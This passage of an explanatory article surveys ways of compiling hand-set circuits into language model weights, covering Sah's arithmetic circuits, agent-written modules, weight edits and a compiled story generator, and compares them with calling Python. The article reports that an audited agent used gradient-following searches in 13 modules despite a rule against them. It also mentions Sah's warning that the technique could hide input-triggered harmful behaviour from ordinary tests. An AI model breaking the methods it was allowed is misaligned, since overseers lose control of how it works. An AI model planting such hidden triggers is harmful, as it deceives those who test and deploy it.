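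The MLPs also differ. Tracr's neurons can add a constant, as when the neuron for "the cat" subtracts 1. Many current models have gated MLPs without such constants. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. If normalisation shrinks a small input tenfold, the output shrinks about a hundredfold. Sah proved that no single layer of this kind can compute a threshold correctly at every scale.

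Finally, Tracr's heads identify positions by their one-hot codes. Granite uses rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B replaces attention with a recurrent mechanism in 24 of its 32 layers.

### Attaching and distilling

The first attempts avoided these obstacles by leaving part of the work to training or by keeping the compiled part outside the model. In Neural Comprehension, a system Weng and colleagues presented in 2024, experts or a language model write rules in RASP, and a compiler turns them into separate modules (Rivadeneira Quintero, *Don't Train It, Write It*, 2026). When a rule applies, its module takes over the language model's output, and accuracy doesn't fall as numbers get longer. Sah adds that adapters trained by gradient descent join the modules to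 the model.

Tracr-Injection, by Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), puts the program inside the model by distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 on examples of the task, with an extra loss term that pulled part of its residual stream towards the values in the compiled network. This is evidence that a compiled model can guide training, but because GPT-2's final weights were trained, it is only weak evidence that hand-set weights can work inside a trained model.

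### A calculator in added dimensions

Sah builds circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication without gradient training and places them in new dimensions added to the model (1,140 in Granite). Every weight between the old and new dimensions is zero, but the extra width still affects normalisation, because the root mean square now averages over 3,700 entries instead of 2,560. This would make the original entries 1.2 times too large, so Sah multiplies their normalisation weights by √(2,560/3,700), or 0.83. Without this correction, Granite's score on the ARC science questions fell by 19 points and Qwen's by 54.

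To deal with the unknown scale, the circuit stores a reference value of 1 next to its numbers. If a 7 arrives as 0.7, the reference arrives as 0.1, and the ratio is still 7. A gated MLP can't divide directly, but a row of its neurons can do so together. Suppose the input weights double from each neuron to the next. If the stored number is also 1, a neuron with weight s responds to a reference signal of size r with

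(sr)² / (1 + e^(sr))

| Weight s | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response at r = 1 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.094 | 0.269 | 0.477 | 0.288 | 0.021 |
| Response at r = 2 | 0.027 | 0.094 | 0.269 | 0.477 | 0.288 | 0.021 | 0.000 |

When the signal doubles, each neuron responds as its right-hand neighbour did before. In a long enough row, the responses therefore add up to 1.187 both before and after the doubling. For a stored 7, each response is seven times as large, and dividing the total by 1.187 gives 7 at any scale the row covers. Sah's weights grow by a factor of about 1.73 instead of 2, which makes the result more precise.

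The circuit also has to move digits between tokens. In Granite, Sah chose the keys so that a head's score is highest at the required distance and negative at all other distances up to 1,024 tokens. If there is nothing to fetch, the head attends to positions that contribute zero, much as Tracr's heads attend to BOS by default. In Qwen, the recurrent layers move the digits, and all eight attention layers are unchanged.

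The calculation then runs through Granite's 40 layers:

1. The first 11 layers find the expression and line up its digits. Granite's tokeniser can split a number of up to six digits in 51 ways, and the circuit has to handle them all. It stays silent if it finds decimals, dollar signs, several operations in a row or numbers that are too long.
2. The next 19 layers compute the answer with carries, as people do on paper.
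3. The last ten layers raise the score of each correct answer token in turn. After the final digit, the circuit's contribution drops to exactly zero and Granite continues the text by itself.

### How well the calculator works

Sah tested numbers of up to six digits. In multiplication, the two factors could have at most seven digits combined, so the test didn't include products of two six-digit numbers. A smaller test, with 12,800 examples, compared the circuits with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices.

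| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Main test: circuit's own digits all correct | 99.17% | 100% |
| Main test: whole number correct | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Main test: unmodified model | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Smaller test: with the circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Smaller test: fine-tuned | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Smaller test: unmodified model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Nonzero weights added | 1.33 million (0.036%) | 2.39 million (0.057%) |

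The first two rows differ mainly because of what the model writes after the circuit has finished. For 9 × −498,202, the circuit in Qwen correctly wrote −4,483,818, but Qwen then added another 0. Granite sometimes continues with a decimal point and more digits, and counting these answers as wrong lowers its score to 90.75%. Its circuit also makes a few real mistakes in BF16, such as −9,082 for −348 × 29, but these disappear in FP32.

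The fine-tuning figures are a poor measure of what training can do. Qwen did worse after fine-tuning than before, so something about the training set-up evidently didn't suit it.

Both models kept their other abilities. On 4,392 reasoning and reading questions, Granite's accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.9% and Qwen's from 66.1% to 66.4%. The circuits didn't activate on any of 10,400 prompts outside their range.

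An earlier version for Granite shows that a component can compute correctly and still make the model less accurate. This version wrote answers one digit per token, whereas Granite normally groups up to three digits in a token. On 60 school maths problems, Granite's accuracy fell from 68% to 37%, although the circuit's arithmetic was right in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong. Granite processed the unfamiliar tokens poorly. It copied "6", "4" as 6.4, and after a correct "1250" it continued with "Wait, that's wrong". Writing the digits in Granite's usual groups raised accuracy to 70%. The specification for such a component therefore has to include the token format that the rest of the model normally uses, as well as the correct number.

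Google's Gemma 4 E4B was harder, and Sah tried only logic circuits in it, not arithmetic. Gemma's last 18 layers share keys and values, and a circuit placed in those layers overwrote them. That circuit got 47.9% of its cases right and activated wrongly on 30 of 60 prompts. Another version didn't account for Gemma's additional scaling steps and got 10.9% right. With the scaling corrected and the circuit moved to the first 19 layers, it got all 64 test cases right.

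All of these results come from a single-author preprint dated 20 November 2026. Sah also ran the finished circuits on a second type of hardware and got very similar scores. This is a useful check on portability but not an independent replication.

### Modules written by an agent

Rivadeneira Quintero had Claude Opus 5.5 add attention heads and neurons inside the existing layers of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. Nearly every added component has a gate, a factor designed to be exactly zero unless the prompt is in the task's format. In each session, Claude could run the model 50 times, on up to 512 prompts each time. It could practise on addition with up to 12 digits and multiplication with up to six. For longer numbers, it could get only an overall accuracy score. Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the final test and the success criteria before the sessions began.

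The first experiment, on addition, also included a version of Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters. One of the adders has 330 neurons and 90 heads in six layers. It checks that the word "Reply" is in its expected position in the fixed prompt, then measures the length of the numbers. For each column of the answer, it fetches the two digits, works out whether a carry arrives from the right and raises the score of the correct digit.

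All ten adders correctly answered every test problem of up to 30 digits, but they check only a limited number of columns for carries. They can fail when the two digits in each of five to eight consecutive columns sum to 9, as in 555,555,555 + 444,444,445. Random tests rarely include such a run, because in random numbers any particular five columns each sum to 9 only once in 100,000 cases.

Claude then wrote modules for multiplication and for four kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Solving the puzzles means working out who holds which object after a series of swaps, whether the last person in a chain of claims is telling the truth, whether a walk ends where it began, and whether a logical expression is true. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in per cent. The second column gives the unmodified model's best accuracy with step-by-step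 reasoning. The fine-tuned models had the same budget of examples.

| Task | Unmodified | Modules | Modules, new wording | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps of seven objects | 18.4 | 99.2 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 28.5 |
| Chain of claims | 83.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 55.8 |
| Walk | 80.8 | 100 | 100 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
| Logical expression | 87.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
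| Multiplication, lengths the model couldn't do | 0.3 | 100 | – | 1.3 | – |

The figures for the modules leave out three Qwen sessions that reached the 12-hour limit without producing a module. The modules did well on new wording because Claude had been told what kinds of rewording to expect. An earlier module for the swaps, written without that information, scored between 25% and 31% on reworded questions. With three objects, it did worse than the unmodified model.

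The module for chains of claims shows why fixed wording matters. It counts the words that mean "lies" and answers yes if the number is even. For "Ana lies. Ben says Ana lies. Does Ben tell the truth?", the count is two, so the answer is yes. Counting gives the correct answer for puzzles in this format but is useless for most other questions about lying.

Five modules together raised the small Qwen model's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 19.95 to 41.05, while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scores at most 35.01. The whole gain comes from six of the 24 subtasks, so the small model did not become better at reasoning in general. More important for composition, the combined model gave the same answers as the original, at equal precision, to 15,845 questions from five other tests, and made the same predictions at about a million positions in encyclopedia text.

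Combining parts doesn't always work this well. In Gemma, none of the multiplication modules could be combined with the swap modules, so Rivadeneira Quintero left multiplication out. Four of the 45 individual modules also had measurable side effects. Precision was again a problem. On a laptop's graphics processor, three of the five Qwen multiplication modules gave the same wrong answer as the original model on an example they had solved on the test hardware.

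### Where the agent's weights came from

Claude's rules banned gradients and numerical optimisers. A separate AI agent audited all 55 finished modules by tracing their weights back to the code that computed them. It found that some constants in 21 modules came from a numerical search, for example over the angles of the rotary embeddings. Thirteen of these searches followed gradients, against the letter of the rule. None of the searches used the answers to task examples, and no session trained the language model itself by backpropagation.

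Claude also had a manual that recorded designs for multiplication, the swaps and the chains of claims from earlier sessions. For the walk and the logical expressions, the manual described only what to compute. All five sessions that failed to produce a module in time were on these two tasks or the swaps.

### Edits that use what a network has learned

The calculator and the modules contain their own algorithms. In *WeightCode*, Li and colleagues used much smaller edits that rely on computation the trained network already performs. One of their transformers had learned the SCAN commands from training data in which "jump" appeared only by itself. It combined "walk", "look" and "run" correctly but got every combination with "jump", such as "jump twice", wrong.

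Given SCAN's grammar, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that set the embedding of "jump" to the average of those three words' embeddings and added an output row for the new action. The program changed only 257 weights, and it raised accuracy on the unseen combinations from 0% to 99.8% without affecting the old commands. Training on commands generated from the same grammar worked about as well, at 99.6%, but changed 152,718 weights.

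This is composition in a fuller sense, because the trained network supplies the grammar for the word that the edit adds. Claude also used eight demonstrations to write an edit that taught a small navigation network to pick up objects. The edit raised the network's success rate from 0% to 98.4%, whereas training it to imitate the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% if it had to keep its old skills. In an image classifier, Claude found neurons that were nearly idle on clean images and turned them into gates that subtract the effect of noise.

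The method depends on having something suitable to reuse. For commands with "around right", the program had to change 25,056 weights and reached only 89.6%. These networks are also all small and specialised, whereas a pretrained language model has far more behaviour to preserve and may not represent its knowledge as neatly.

### A trained network as the compiled part

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story generator that had been trained on 50 million characters of simple stories rather than programmed by hand. During training, they restricted it to on/off neurons and small whole numbers, so that the compiled sums never exceed 256 in size and BF16 can store them exactly. As a result, the compiled version matched the original character for character in the tested runs. It takes up 40 layers, placed before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

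When a user asks for a story, the new layers generate it and suppress the output of Qwen's own layers. Each character takes one forward pass, compared with about 25,000 for QwenPU, which runs a different story model on a processor compiled into Qwen. The new generator predicts unseen stories less accurately, needing 1.145 bits per character to encode them, compared with 0.894 for QwenPU's story model. The combined model also takes up 18.1 GB, although 0.8 billion BF16 weights need only about 1.6 GB.

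*LM²* shows that a compiler can handle a function people can't write down, provided that somebody first trains a network to suit the compiler. But the story generator and Qwen barely interact. A program outside the network uses Qwen to determine whether the user wants a story and, if so, runs the generator, as it could with a separate model.

### Compared with calling Python

Sah also tested the obvious alternative, a script that recognises the expression and passes it to Python:

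| | Accuracy | What it adds to the model | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that calls Python | 100% | Nothing | Maintain the script and a safe place to run code |
| Sah's circuits | 97.1% and 99.5% | 1.1 GiB of memory in Granite, 2.7 GiB in Qwen | Recompile for each tokeniser and architecture |
| Agent's multiplication modules | 100% on 13 to 20 digits, in one format | 63 to 197 million matrix entries, including zeros | Write and test again for each model |

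Python is clearly better in this comparison. It also does division, handles numbers of any length, and can run new functions without changes to the model. Sah's circuits slow the model down even when there is nothing to calculate. With the efficient version of the software, processing a prompt of 2,048 tokens takes 36% longer in Granite and 49% longer in Qwen.

Python is also easier to maintain. Sah wrote a compiler that reads a model's settings and tokeniser and builds a new circuit in seconds, but it works only for model designs that somebody has already worked out, and a new architecture can differ a lot, as Gemma's did. Developers who compress a model to eight or four bits per weight must keep the circuit at higher precision, because rounding its weights that coarsely destroys it. For the harder modules, the median agent session took 4.5 hours. Further training could damage any of these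 components, as it damaged the written game networks.

The case for compiled weights is that they work where Python isn't available. Some organisations use isolated machines or don't allow a model to run code. A compiled circuit is part of the model file and needs no interpreter. It also doesn't interrupt generation, which helps a server that handles many requests at once. In Sah's test of calculations in the middle of a sentence, the models got 98% and 100% of 50 cases right and continued the text.

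But a file that contains everything is harder to inspect than a call to Python, which leaves a record that people can read. Sah warns that somebody could use the same technique to hide harmful behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, since the added circuit does nothing on other inputs.

Exact arithmetic may also be less useful than it seems, however the model gets it. Sah's circuits raised accuracy on 1,319 school maths problems by only 0.99 points in Granite and 0.76 in Qwen. Rivadeneira Quintero gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a perfect external calculator for a set of problems with large numbers. Its score rose from 23.5% to 28.25% when the calculator handled addition and subtraction, and to 32% when it handled all four operations. Most of the remaining mistakes must come from deciding what to calculate, which neither a circuit nor a calculator can fix.

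Sah's design also lacks the advantage a built-in component would have over a tool call, which is that later layers can use its result immediately. No weights lead from the circuit's dimensions to the model's own, so Granite can use the sum only after it appears in the text, as it would use an answer from Python.
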